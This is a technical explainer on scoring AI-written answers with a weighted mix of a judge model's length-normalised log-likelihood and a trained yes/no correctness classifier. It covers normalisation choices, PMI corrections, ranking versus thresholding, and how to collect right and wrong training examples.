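# Scoring AI Answers by Combining Model Likelihood with a Trained Correctness Classifier

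## The two scores and what a combined score is used for

One way to grade AI-written answers automatically is to take a weighted sum of two probabilities. The first is the probability that a language model assigns to the words of the answer. The second is the probability that the answer is correct, as estimated by a classifier trained on right and wrong answers. The method has no single inventor, and versions of it appear in machine translation, code generation, step-by-step reasoning and research on confidence estimation.

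Simpler methods are enough for many grading tasks. A multiple-choice test comes with an answer key. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points out that maths problems, code and logic puzzles have well-structured reference answers that a simple rule can check. Programs can also be run against unit tests, but Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* that these tests take a lot of labour to write and can't assess prose, such as a summary of what a piece of code does.

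The trouble starts with free-form answers. Take the question "Which planet has the shortest day?" and four candidate answers:

- A: "Jupiter."
- B: "Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours."
- C: "Saturn, at about ten and a half hours."
- D: "Mercury is the planet with the shortest day."

A and B are correct. C has Saturn's rotation about right, but Saturn comes second. D looks like a mix-up between a short day and a short year, since Mercury circles the Sun in 88 Earth days but turns very slowly.

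Exact matching against the key "Jupiter" accepts A and rejects B. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) calls exact matching brittle because correct answers are often paraphrased or include an explanation. Counting shared words is more forgiving but can be worse. If the reference answer is B, candidate A contains one of its eight words and C contains three ("about", "ten", "hours"), so the wrong answer, C, scores higher than the correct answer, A. *EmbGen* (2026), which graded question answering with word-overlap metrics, warns that correct but heavily paraphrased answers may score low, and adds a language-model judge to assess correctness.

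A person could grade all four candidates in seconds, but grading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds that human graders are not always consistent. Another language model therefore does the grading. The simplest method is to ask that model for a mark and read what it writes. The two scores described next use the model's internal probabilities instead.

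### From token probabilities to a combined score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These are conditional probabilities, and the notation P(a | b) means "the probability of a, given b". Write x for the prompt, y for the candidate answer and yₜ for the answer's t-th token. The probability of the whole answer is then the product of its token probabilities, as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, set out:

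P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Multiplying many numbers below 1 soon gives something tiny, so the usual practice is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability is 0 for a certainty and grows more negative as the probability falls. For an answer of T tokens, the likelihood score is the average:

L(x, y) = (1/T) · Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Wang and colleagues give the same formula for what they call probability-based judging. Dividing by T, known as length normalisation, stops an answer from scoring lower merely because it is long. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, their natural logs are −0.69, −0.69 and −1.39, and L is −0.92.

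The model that supplies these probabilities is called the judge model. It reads the finished answer without generating any text, and the grader looks up the probability it assigns to each token in that answer. The judge can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) classifies the use of one model's probabilities to score another model's text as "peer" evaluation. The judge must expose its probabilities, which some commercial models do not.

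The classifier score takes extra training. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. Here the examples are question-answer pairs with a label, right or wrong, and some of the wrong pairs may be deliberate constructions. The score is

C(x, y) = P("yes, correct" | x, y)

Training lowers −log C on right answers and −log(1 − C) on wrong ones. The loss is larger for confident mistakes, so a wrong answer has a loss of 4.6 when C = 0.99 and 0.9 when C = 0.6.

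The combined score is then

S(x, y) = (1 − α) · L(x, y) + α · C(x, y)

where the mixing weight α runs from 0 (likelihood only) to 1 (classifier only). Developers normally choose it on labelled examples kept out of training. Since L runs from 0 down without limit and C stays between 0 and 1, some rescaling usually comes first, and C may enter as its logarithm or another transform.

*LEVER* (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023), an older system, has a language model write several programs for each task, runs them, and multiplies each program's generation probability by a trained verifier's probability that the program is correct. In the paper's example, the task is to count the students in a class who are between 20 and 30 years old. The program with the highest generation probability, 0.35, lists the students' names instead of counting them. The verifier gives it 0.15, so the product is about 0.05.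 Two other programs count the students. Their generation probabilities are lower, at 0.27 and 0.13, but the verifier gives them 0.85 and 0.95. Both return the same number, so LEVER adds their products and selects that number because its total, 0.35, is the highest.

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so apart from that pooling of identical results, LEVER's ranking is the same as S's with α at one half, log C in place of C, and the total log-probability in place of the average. The product is the joint probability that the model writes this program and that the program passes verification. Averaging over tokens or moving α away from one half loses that interpretation, but can fit the task better if the development data support the change.

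In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) question whether the two scores should be added at all. They queried the same untuned language models for the probability of an answer and for the probability that a given answer is correct. The two queries should agree in principle, but answers with a high probability on one could do badly on the other. The first can go wrong when probability is spread over several contradictory answers, and the second when the model is poorly calibrated (its stated probabilities do not match how often it is right) or sensitive to wording. Jacob and colleagues argue that with calibration this poor, a direct sum may not be meaningful or consistent, and they propose a game-theoretic procedure instead. This is a reasonable objection to raw sums. But the scores are only worth combining because they disagree, since one would be redundant if they always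 ranked answers alike.

### "Generative" and "discriminative"

Papers often call the likelihood score "generative" and the classifier score "discriminative". Jacob and colleagues use the words this way, to distinguish the probability that a model generates an answer from the probability that the answer is correct.

Other papers use "generative" and "discriminative" to describe how the model is built. The "generative verifier" of Zhang and colleagues is a language model fine-tuned to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" with a single token, and its score is the probability of the token Yes. They call it generative because it gives its verdict as ordinary next-token text, with no added scoring layer. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) likewise call a model "discriminative" if an extra layer outputs a number, and "generative" if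 the score is a Yes/No token probability. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) puts models scored by Yes/No token probabilities in a hybrid class.

By the definitions above, a generative verifier's probability of Yes is a classifier score, because it is the probability that a model fine-tuned on labelled answers assigns to a verdict. This is still true when the verifier writes out its reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues sample 32 written rationales for each answer and average the probability of Yes over them, and the result is still the probability of a verdict, not of the answer's wording.

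LEVER put the verifier's output into the same formula for all four of its datasets, even though it used two kinds of verifier. For three datasets, the verifier was a model trained to output "yes" or "no" as a token. For the fourth, a set of grade-school maths problems, it was a different kind of model with an added scoring layer. Pan and colleagues' scheme would put these two kinds of verifier in opposite categories.

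"Logprob" is another misleading label. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a "Generative judge", which writes Yes or No, with a "Logprob judge", which computes log P(Yes) − log P(No). The Logprob judge's score is a verdict on a logarithmic scale rather than a likelihood score, and the sigmoid function converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

A single network can supply both scores. Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers both to judge solutions and to write correct ones, and such a model assigns a probability to the answer as well as to the verdict. Gu and colleagues describe a method that gets both probabilities from one pass through the model. It appends "Yes" to the text and multiplies the probability of the answer's tokens by the probability of "Yes".

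### Ranking, accepting and averaging

The score S can serve three purposes, and a score that is good for one may be poor for another. The purposes differ in how they are affected when every answer to a given prompt gets the same bonus or penalty. Suppose the score is S(x, y) + c(x), where c depends on the prompt x but not on the answer y.

Such shifts are to be expected, particularly in the likelihood score, L. "Which planet has the shortest day?" has a handful of natural answers, while "Why does Jupiter spin so fast?" has thousands of acceptable wordings. The model divides its probability among many more answers to the second question, so even an excellent explanation may get a lower L than a wrong one-word reply to the first.

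The shift does not change the ranking of candidates for one prompt, because c(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from another, as in a comparison of A with C. Such rankings are usually used for best-of-N selection, in which a system samples N answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) makes the same point about reward models, which are models trained to score responses: adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change any best-of-N choice.

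Ranking requires a score that can distinguish small differences in quality between answers to the same question, and a score that correlates well with quality overall may not do this. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across the whole set, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing answers by these scores achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Part of the problem was ties, which affected 67% of the pairs. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) also found that language-model judges did markedly worse when they marked answers one at a time than when they selected among them, because they often gave different answers the same mark. Token probabilities are much finer-grained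 than marks out of ten, so a combined score should rarely produce ties, but it may still rank the answers in the wrong order.

Ranking also can't reject every candidate. If the only candidates were C and D, best-of-N would still return one of them. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call this picking the least bad option. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

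Accepting or rejecting a single answer therefore requires a fixed threshold τ. The answer is kept if S is at least τ, and otherwise withheld or passed to a person. Here c(x) matters because a bonus of 0.3 can lift a bad answer above τ, and there is no second candidate with the same bonus to cancel it. Rho and Lee dealt with this by letting human labellers reject every candidate for a prompt. Their reward model learned a zero point from those rejections, so a score above zero meant "acceptable for this prompt".

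A classifier trained on right and wrong labels has a similar reference point, since C = 0.5 ought to mean an even chance of being correct. The likelihood score has no such point. Adding it to C may improve the ranking but make 0.5 less meaningful as a threshold, so a new threshold has to be set on labelled data. That threshold may not work the same way on other data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a dataset. The same thresholds kept 26 to 35% of the other half, and 46 to 60% of a related dataset for five of the six reward models.

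Filtering a large pool of answers to many prompts, for instance to choose training data, also requires scores that are comparable across prompts. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger model size, the model trained without this information was slightly better at ordering answers within a prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). But when each model selected its top 30% of answers from the whole pool, that model's selections were worse by 0.118 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The experiment used reward models rather than combined scores, but the algebra of the shift is the same.

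Comparing AI systems by average score is more reliable when they answer the same questions. If two systems answer the same 500 questions and the same judge scores both, each c(x) enters both averages and cancels when the averages are compared. If they answer different questions, the c(x) terms do not cancel, and a system can come out ahead because its questions tend to attract high scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by giving five language models different mixes of prompts in twenty arrangements. The ranking by average score differed from the ranking on the full set in between 0 and 12 of the arrangements, depending on the reward model.

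Average scores can be hard to compare even when the questions are identical. Scores for some prompts may spread over a range ten times wider than for others, and those prompts will then dominate the average even though the order of answers within each prompt is unchanged. When the questions match, scores must therefore share a common unit across prompts, though not a common zero point. Reading an average of 0.8 as "about 80% of the answers are correct" also requires the score to be a calibrated probability, which a weighted sum of L and C is not.

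## Scoring an answer by its likelihood

The likelihood score takes no labelled examples and no training. It does involve a few choices that can change which answer comes out on top. The basic procedure is the same for every candidate answer:

1. Choose a prompt template, such as "Question: … Answer:", and keep it fixed.
2. Put the question into the template, append the candidate answer and split the whole text into tokens.
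3. Run the judge over the sequence once to get its next-token probabilities at every position.
4. For each token of the answer, look up the log-probability that the judge gave it one position earlier. Leave out the tokens of the prompt.
5. Add up these log-probabilities and divide by the number of answer tokens.

Researchers call this teacher forcing, because at every step the judge continues from the actual text instead of its own predictions. One pass is enough even for a long answer, since the judge processes all positions in parallel. Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the prediction for the first answer token is at the last token of the prompt, and code that is off by one scores the wrong tokens. Leaving out the prompt matters when the score is an average, since a 40-token prompt would outweigh a two-token answer. In a sum, the prompt's tokens would only add the same constant to every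 candidate.

Some papers report the score on another scale. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, uses exp(L), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If L is −0.92, exp(L) is 0.40. Perplexity, an older measure, is the reciprocal, exp(−L), or about 2.5 here. Both give the same ranking as L, except that a lower perplexity is better. Although exp(L) lies between 0 and 1, it is a typical probability per token, not the probability that the answer is correct. A false answer can still score high, because many tokens in ordinary English are predictable whether or not the sentence is true.

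### The prompt and the judge

The score depends on all the text before the answer, including spaces. Most tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. For this reason, *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models on multiple-choice questions, adds a space before each option letter.

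A wrong template can do more damage. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran part of their experiment on a Llama 3.1 model with a Llama 2-style template. The model didn't stop at the end of its answers but kept generating text up to the 64-token limit. The median length was 45 words, compared with 7 with the right template.

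When a model reasons before it answers, *LUMOS* puts the reasoning between the question and the answer. This makes sense if the grader wants to test the reasoning too, but the likelihood then mostly measures whether the answer matches the reasoning. For example, if the reasoning ends in "so it must be Saturn", the answer "Saturn" is almost certain.

The prompt can also hold a source text or a reference answer. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for machine translation in three language pairs, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as judges. The two smaller judges did better with a reference translation, while the largest did better with the source text. In order of size, the judges' average correlations with human ratings were 0.521, 0.531 and 0.536 with the reference, and 0.456, 0.466 and 0.566 with the source. A plausible reason for the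 difference is that a small model can recognise text that resembles a reference, while scoring against the source requires some ability to translate. Most of the largest judge's lead over the middle one with source texts came from Hebrew to English, where their correlations were 0.491 and 0.293.

A bigger judge isn't always better, though. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared perplexity with human ratings on eight datasets, ranging from news summaries to reasoning problems. The average correlation was 0.295 for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and 0.288 for the version with 8 billion. Mistral, another small model, reached 0.324. These models are now old, but it still makes sense to try several judges on labelled examples before paying for the largest.

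The provider of any judge model has to return log-probabilities for text that the user supplies, not just for text that the model generates, because the candidate answer already exists. Murugadoss and colleagues report perplexity results for their five open models but not for GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Running an open-weight judge on one's own hardware avoids the problem.

### Dividing by length

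This example again uses the question "Which planet has the shortest day?" The log-probabilities below are invented, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

| Candidate | Tokens | Sum | Mean per token | Mean per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Jupiter." (correct) | 2 | −1.2 | −0.60 | −0.15 |
| B: "Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours." (correct) | 10 | −8.0 | −0.80 | −0.18 |
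| C: "Saturn, at about ten and a half hours." (wrong) | 10 | −11.0 | −1.10 | −0.29 |
| D: "Mercury is the planet with the shortest day." (wrong) | 9 | −4.5 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

A ranks first by the sum, mainly because it is short and has fewer negative numbers to add up. B is as correct as A and more informative, yet it ranks third, behind D.

D ranks first by mean log-probability. Suppose that "Mercury" has a log-probability of −3.6, or about a 1 in 37 chance. The other eight tokens total −0.9, or about −0.11 each, because the sentence mostly repeats the question after "Mercury". The judge gave the mistake a low probability, but averaging it with eight easy tokens still gives D a high score.

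These numbers leave out the end-of-answer token, which marks where the text stops. Lee and colleagues include it. Without it, the score doesn't penalize an answer for breaking off halfway. Including it affects short answers most. If the token had a log-probability of −0.3 after every candidate, A's mean would rise from −0.60 to −0.50 and D's only from −0.50 to −0.48, leaving D narrowly in first place.

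Easy tokens accumulate in real answers as well. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) divided long responses into 20 segments by position and averaged the log-probability in each. The average rose steadily from the first segment to the last, so longer responses had higher means. The paper attributes this to the judge becoming more confident as the preceding text grows. Using the mean therefore removes the bias towards short answers but may introduce one towards long answers.

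Dividing by characters or bytes keeps the score from depending on how a judge splits text into tokens. Two judges that give a string the same probability but split it into different numbers of tokens will have different per-token means but the same per-character mean. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, compared the sum, the per-token mean and the per-character mean on multiple-choice tests. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters got 64.8% right by the sum, 82.8% by the per-token mean and 83.8% by the per-character mean. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the same model got 50.8% right by the sum, 47.1% by the per-token mean and 47.0% by the per-character mean.

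The correct and incorrect options had similar lengths in both datasets, so a preference for short or long options could only cause errors. On HellaSwag, the wrong options chosen by the sum tended to be short, and dividing by length reduced that tendency. On MedQA, dividing by length seemed to create a bias that the sum didn't have. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small language models, also found mixed results. The per-character mean was often the better choice on HellaSwag and on a test of physical common sense, but the per-token mean did better for some of the fine-tuned models.

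#### Partial normalisation

A compromise is to divide the sum by T^β, where T is the number of tokens and β is an exponent between 0 and 1. The result is the sum when β = 0 and the mean when β = 1. In the example, A stays ahead of D for any β below about 0.88. But no β in that range puts B above D, so partial normalisation can put a correct answer first here but does not rank both correct answers above both wrong ones.

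In *LBR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in recommender systems that choose products by generating their titles token by token. They divided the products into five groups by title length. With the plain sum, the system recommended too many products with short titles. With length normalisation, it recommended too many with long titles, and accuracy could fall even when the exponent was close to 0.

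They trace the problem to forced tokens. The system may only produce titles that exist in the catalogue, and after a few tokens there may be just one title left that fits. Generating the rest of that title then barely lowers its likelihood. They therefore measure length by taking log₂ of the number of tokens the catalogue allows at each step and adding up the results. A step with eight possible tokens adds 3 to the length, and a forced token adds nothing. This works well for catalogues, but it doesn't transfer directly to free-form answers, which have no list of permitted continuations.

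*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) reports a controlled test that shows how large the trade-off can be. Models saw a photograph, for example of a bird, and chose among four descriptions. In one version the correct description was short and the three wrong ones were long, and in another the lengths were reversed. Without any correction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly 26.6% of the time when the right description was short and 93.4% of the time when it was long. Fully normalising for length changed these figures to 41.9% and 85.8%. An exponent of 0.1 changed them only slightly, to 30.5% and 92.2%.

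The direction of this effect is puzzling. Dividing a negative total by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so the paper's formula should help long options, but here it helped short ones. The experiment is better evidence that a length correction helps in some cases and hurts in others than it is of which option lengths a given correction helps.

Length normalisation also has a theoretical drawback. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) points out that a normalised value is no longer the probability that the model would produce the answer. The paper recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers, where the raw values become extremely small. In its own long-answer experiments, normalising made only minor and inconsistent differences. The paper's advice is a sensible default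 when all the candidates have similar lengths, but it helps less with a mixture like A and B.

### Probability split among valid answers

A correct answer can get a low score because of its wording as well as its length. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so every good wording takes some probability from the others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option. The correct option, "Whirlpool bath", is a rare phrase and gets little, so "Puddle" can score higher.

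Their correction compares the answer's probability with the question and without it:

PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. A rare phrase has a low P(y), so subtracting log P(y) makes up for its rarity. In practice, estimates of P(y) without any context vary wildly, so Holtzman and colleagues replace P(y) with the probability of the answer after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is:".

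By Bayes' rule, PMI equals log P(x | y) − log P(x). All the candidates share the same question x, so ranking them by PMI is the same as ranking them by how probable they make the question. This explains both the method's appeal and a weakness. Candidate D, "Mercury is the planet with the shortest day", would make the question "Which planet has the shortest day?" very likely, since it contains most of the same words. The subtraction would not stop D from scoring well, and would probably raise it further above A.

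The 2021 results, from the largest GPT-3 model, were mixed in an instructive way. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Test | Sum | Mean per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science with common sense) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI did best on most of the datasets, but each of the three methods was best on at least one, and the gaps were large. Holtzman and colleagues also had the model score the options without seeing the question. On HellaSwag it chose correctly 43.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so some of what looks like fit to the prompt is just the model giving natural-sounding sentences a higher likelihood.

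Three years later, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues tested the sum, both means and PMI on 15 open models and ten benchmarks. The per-character mean was the best choice for all 15 models on HellaSwag and for none of them on OpenBookQA. *OLMES* therefore specifies PMI for three of the benchmarks, the per-character mean for five and the plain sum for two. Published results are hard to compare without such a convention. For example, Falcon-7B's reported scores on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, ranged from 42.4% to 49.7%, depending on the normalisation and other details of the set-up.

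Split probability doesn't always change which option scores highest. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by adding up the probability that goes to synonyms of each option. It also shows that the competition can't change the top choice when the total probability of strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose those options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, and all the strings outside the list share 0.10. Even if the whole 0.10 belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach only 0.35 and still lose. With free-form answers, however, the strings outside the list usually hold most of the probability, so this guarantee rarely applies.

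#### Several different correct answers

The problem gets worse when a question has several correct answers that aren't paraphrases of each other. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What's an example of a noble gas?" Helium and oganesson are both correct, but no one would expect a model to produce them equally often.

They work out what the likelihood should be for an idealised model that only gives answers it takes to be valid. For such a model, the likelihood is a product:

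P(y | x) = V(y) · s(y)

V(y) is the model's probability that y is a valid answer, and y's share, s(y), is the probability of choosing y from among the valid answers if y is valid. Suppose oganesson has V = 0.95 but a share of 0.01, because people seldom mention it. Its likelihood is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. Nitrogen, which is not a noble gas, might have V = 0.05 and a share of 0.30 if it were valid, so its likelihood is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. The wrong answer gets a higher likelihood than the right one, even though the model's probabilities of validity are nearly perfect.

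Rodriguez and colleagues remove the share by prompting the model a second time, now for an incorrect answer. The idealised model gives y with probability (1 − V(y)) · s′(y), where s′ is the share among incorrect answers. If the two shares are equal, dividing the first probability by the second cancels them and leaves V / (1 − V), the odds that y is valid. For oganesson this is 0.0095 / 0.0005, or 19 to 1 in favour. For nitrogen it is 0.015 / 0.285, or 19 to 1 against. On the log scale, the division becomes a subtraction:

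corrected score = log P(y | x) − log P(y | request for an incorrect answer)

PMI applies the same idea with less compute, using the unconditional probability of y in place of the second prompt. The derivation assumes that s and s′ are equal, which Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge they can't verify. Models may also be poor at giving wrong answers on request, since their training concentrates on right ones.

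The tests of these scores used fixed sets of correct and incorrect answers, with Google's Gemma models as judges. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect answer to the same prompt. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Likelihood (sum) | PMI | Minus the incorrect-answer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.645 |
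| Python programming | 0.657 | 0.729 | 0.711 |
| Giving examples of a category | 0.669 | 0.777 | 0.812 |

The plain likelihood did little better than guessing on the first task. One prompt in that task asked for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. A short, generic email with too few placeholders had a higher likelihood than a longer one that followed the instruction. The AUROC on that prompt was 0.431, which is worse than guessing. PMI raised it to 0.853.

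Some of this improvement may come from correcting for length rather than rarity. The baseline sums log-probabilities, which favours short answers, and subtracting a second sum over the same tokens partly offsets that bias. A comparison with the per-token mean would have helped separate the two effects.

Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately made the programming task hard for likelihood in another way, by changing the variable names in all the correct solutions to capital letters. This leaves a program's behaviour intact but makes its text unusual. Both corrections improved the AUROC on this task. They also measured how well each score correlated with the model's own Yes/No verdict on the answer. They state that both corrections improved this correlation on every task, but in their results PMI lowered it on programming from 0.341 to 0.224, even though PMI made the score better at separating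 right answers from wrong ones.

### Fluent text and true text

Likelihood works best when a small change makes a sentence clearly worse. Linguists use it to test whether a model has learned a grammatical rule. For example, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares the summed log-probabilities of "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The sentences differ by only one word, so length, topic and style can't explain a difference in score.

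Averaging over a long answer reduces this sensitivity. If one wrong word lowers the log-probability by 6, the mean of a three-token answer falls by 2, but the mean of a 200-token answer falls by only 0.03. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (Hsu, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in speech. When a recording changed abruptly, such as from one speaker to another, the better models' probabilities dropped briefly just after the change, but ordinary variation over the whole recording masked this drop.

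They tried several alternatives, including the worst average over any half-second window and an average over only the half second after the change. They also had models continue recordings and scored the results. Their methods raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.64 to as much as 0.80. A grader of written answers could likewise use the worst stretch of tokens as well as the mean. But this only works for errors that have a low likelihood under the judge model, as an abrupt change of voice does in speech, and false statements in text often have a high one.

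The human ratings collected by Murugadoss and colleagues roughly follow this pattern. For criteria about the text itself, such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, against 0.44 for a written mark from a prompted model. On a collection of reasoning problems with step-by-step solutions, perplexity's correlation was 0.159, against 0.392 for a model prompted with a full marking guide. However, perplexity did best of all, at 0.448, on a dataset of knowledge and problem-solving tasks where the ratings covered completeness and factual accuracy. Good answers in that dataset may also have been better written, in which case a measure of fluency would also correlate with those ratings.

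The more serious weakness is that scoring by likelihood can reward fluent falsehoods. A language model learns which statements people tend to write, and Holtzman and colleagues note that this is different from what is plausible or true. A widespread misconception can easily be more probable than the correct answer, particularly if the correct answer uses technical terms. Wang, Larionov and colleagues call this likelihood bias, in which the evaluator gives inflated scores to fluent text that is incorrect or made up. A larger judge with more knowledge may reduce the problem, but it still scores the wording, so a true statement will lose points for awkward language while a fluent false one will not.

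#### Trusting a single answer

Accepting or rejecting a single answer is harder than ranking, because the effects of the question no longer cancel out. Lee and colleagues tested whether likelihood could show which individual answers to trust. They generated questions from technical documents and encyclopedia articles, then had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer from memory. Each answer's score was exp(L), calculated by the model that wrote it. An answer counted as correct if it contained the short answer on record. They set their success criteria before running the tests, so they couldn't choose a favourable measure afterwards.

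The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the model and the documents, which is better than guessing but not good enough for the purpose. For the Llama model, the mean score over 2,860 questions was 0.648, but only 7.3% of the answers were correct. Even in the highest-scoring tenth, only 24.1% of answers were correct, compared with 1.0% in the lowest-scoring tenth.

The faulty Llama 2 template affected about half of these Llama answers, so the exact figures are unreliable. Correcting the template didn't help the score, whose AUROC on the technical documents fell from 0.649 to 0.602.

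To get a better signal, Lee and colleagues tried three other measures from the same token probabilities: the lowest probability of any token, the average uncertainty at each position, and the gap between the two most probable tokens. Their AUROC was in much the same range, 0.57 to 0.82. Rescaling the finished score could bring the average down from 0.648 to nearer the true accuracy, but it couldn't change the order of the answers. Rescaling the token probabilities did change the order, but it improved the AUROC in at most 5 of 13 cases. They also tried defining a correct answer by how many words it shared with the reference. This allowed for paraphrases and so counted more answers as correct, but the AUROC was lower, at 0.55 to 0.72.

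The test was hard because the questions were about details of particular documents, the models were small, and almost all their answers were wrong. Each model was also judging text it had just produced, which tends to have a high likelihood by construction. A strong judge scoring another model's answers on familiar topics could do better. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues used fixed sets of answers, compared answers only within the same prompt, and included a judge with 31 billion parameters, and plain likelihood reached only 0.575 to 0.669.

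One possible fix is to fine-tune the judge on correct answers, so that it gives them a higher probability. *Punching Above Their Weight* tried this on multiple-choice tasks. Ranking the options by likelihood usually worked better after this training than after training the model to output the letter of the correct option. But this method was still far less accurate than a model trained on correct and incorrect options together. Training on correct answers alone gives the model no examples of the mistakes it needs to recognize.

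## Training and testing the yes/no classifier

A classifier can learn to reject fluent, high-likelihood mistakes only if its training data contains such mistakes. The network and loss function are standard. Most of the effort goes into finding wrong answers that the classifier can't identify by length, style or vocabulary alone.

### Collecting right answers

Right answers can come from an existing dataset, from human writers, or from a language model whose output a program checks against a reference. Taking right and wrong answers from the same source is safest. If people write all the right answers and a model writes all the wrong ones, the classifier can get a low loss just by distinguishing human writing from model writing. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere.

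Checking only the final answer lets bad reasoning through. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, had Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters write reasoned solutions to StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer. The final answer was correct in 59% of the solutions, but GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those. This is an extreme case because a guess at a yes/no question is right half the time.

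They then trained classifiers on correct answers whose reasoning varied in quality and had each one choose among five solutions. One solution had valid reasoning, two had the right answer with flawed reasoning, and two were wrong. Training on solutions with validated reasoning made the classifier better at finding the valid one. When the "right" examples were flawed solutions with the correct answer pasted on the end, the classifier picked the valid solution little more often than the 20% expected from guessing. But replacing unvalidated solutions with validated ones in training hardly changed how often it chose a solution with a correct final answer. Labels based on the final answer are therefore good enough only if people won't rely on the reasoning.

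Having GPT-4 check every solution is expensive. As a cheaper filter, Kawabata and Sugawara ran a knockout tournament in which the small model compared pairs of its own correct solutions, and they kept the winner for training. The classifier then chose the valid solution 39.0% of the time on StrategyQA, up from 30.1%, and 53.1% of the time on the ARC-Challenge science questions, up from 38.9%. However, too many rounds may favour longer solutions, which would let the classifier use length as a new shortcut.

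Labels can also measure something other than correctness. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reran an experiment on grade-school maths problems with different limits on answer length. At 224 tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. At 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers the checker could read were correct. Many answers marked wrong in the original data had been cut off by the length limit, and a classifier trained on them would learn to detect unfinished text.

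### Making wrong answers

The easiest way to create "no" examples is to pair each question with the answer to a different question. If every answer appears once with its own question and once with another, the classifier can't predict the label from the answer alone and has to use the question too. But this mostly teaches the classifier to judge relevance, because it can reject many wrong pairs by comparing topics. For example, it can reject a sentence about photosynthesis as the answer to "Which planet has the shortest day?" because the topics don't match.

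Pairing a question with the answer to another question on the same topic makes the classifier's task harder, but some of these mismatched pairs will be correct by accident. For example, "Jupiter" is the right answer to both "Which planet is the largest?" and "Which planet has the shortest day?" Someone has to check a sample of such pairs before using them.

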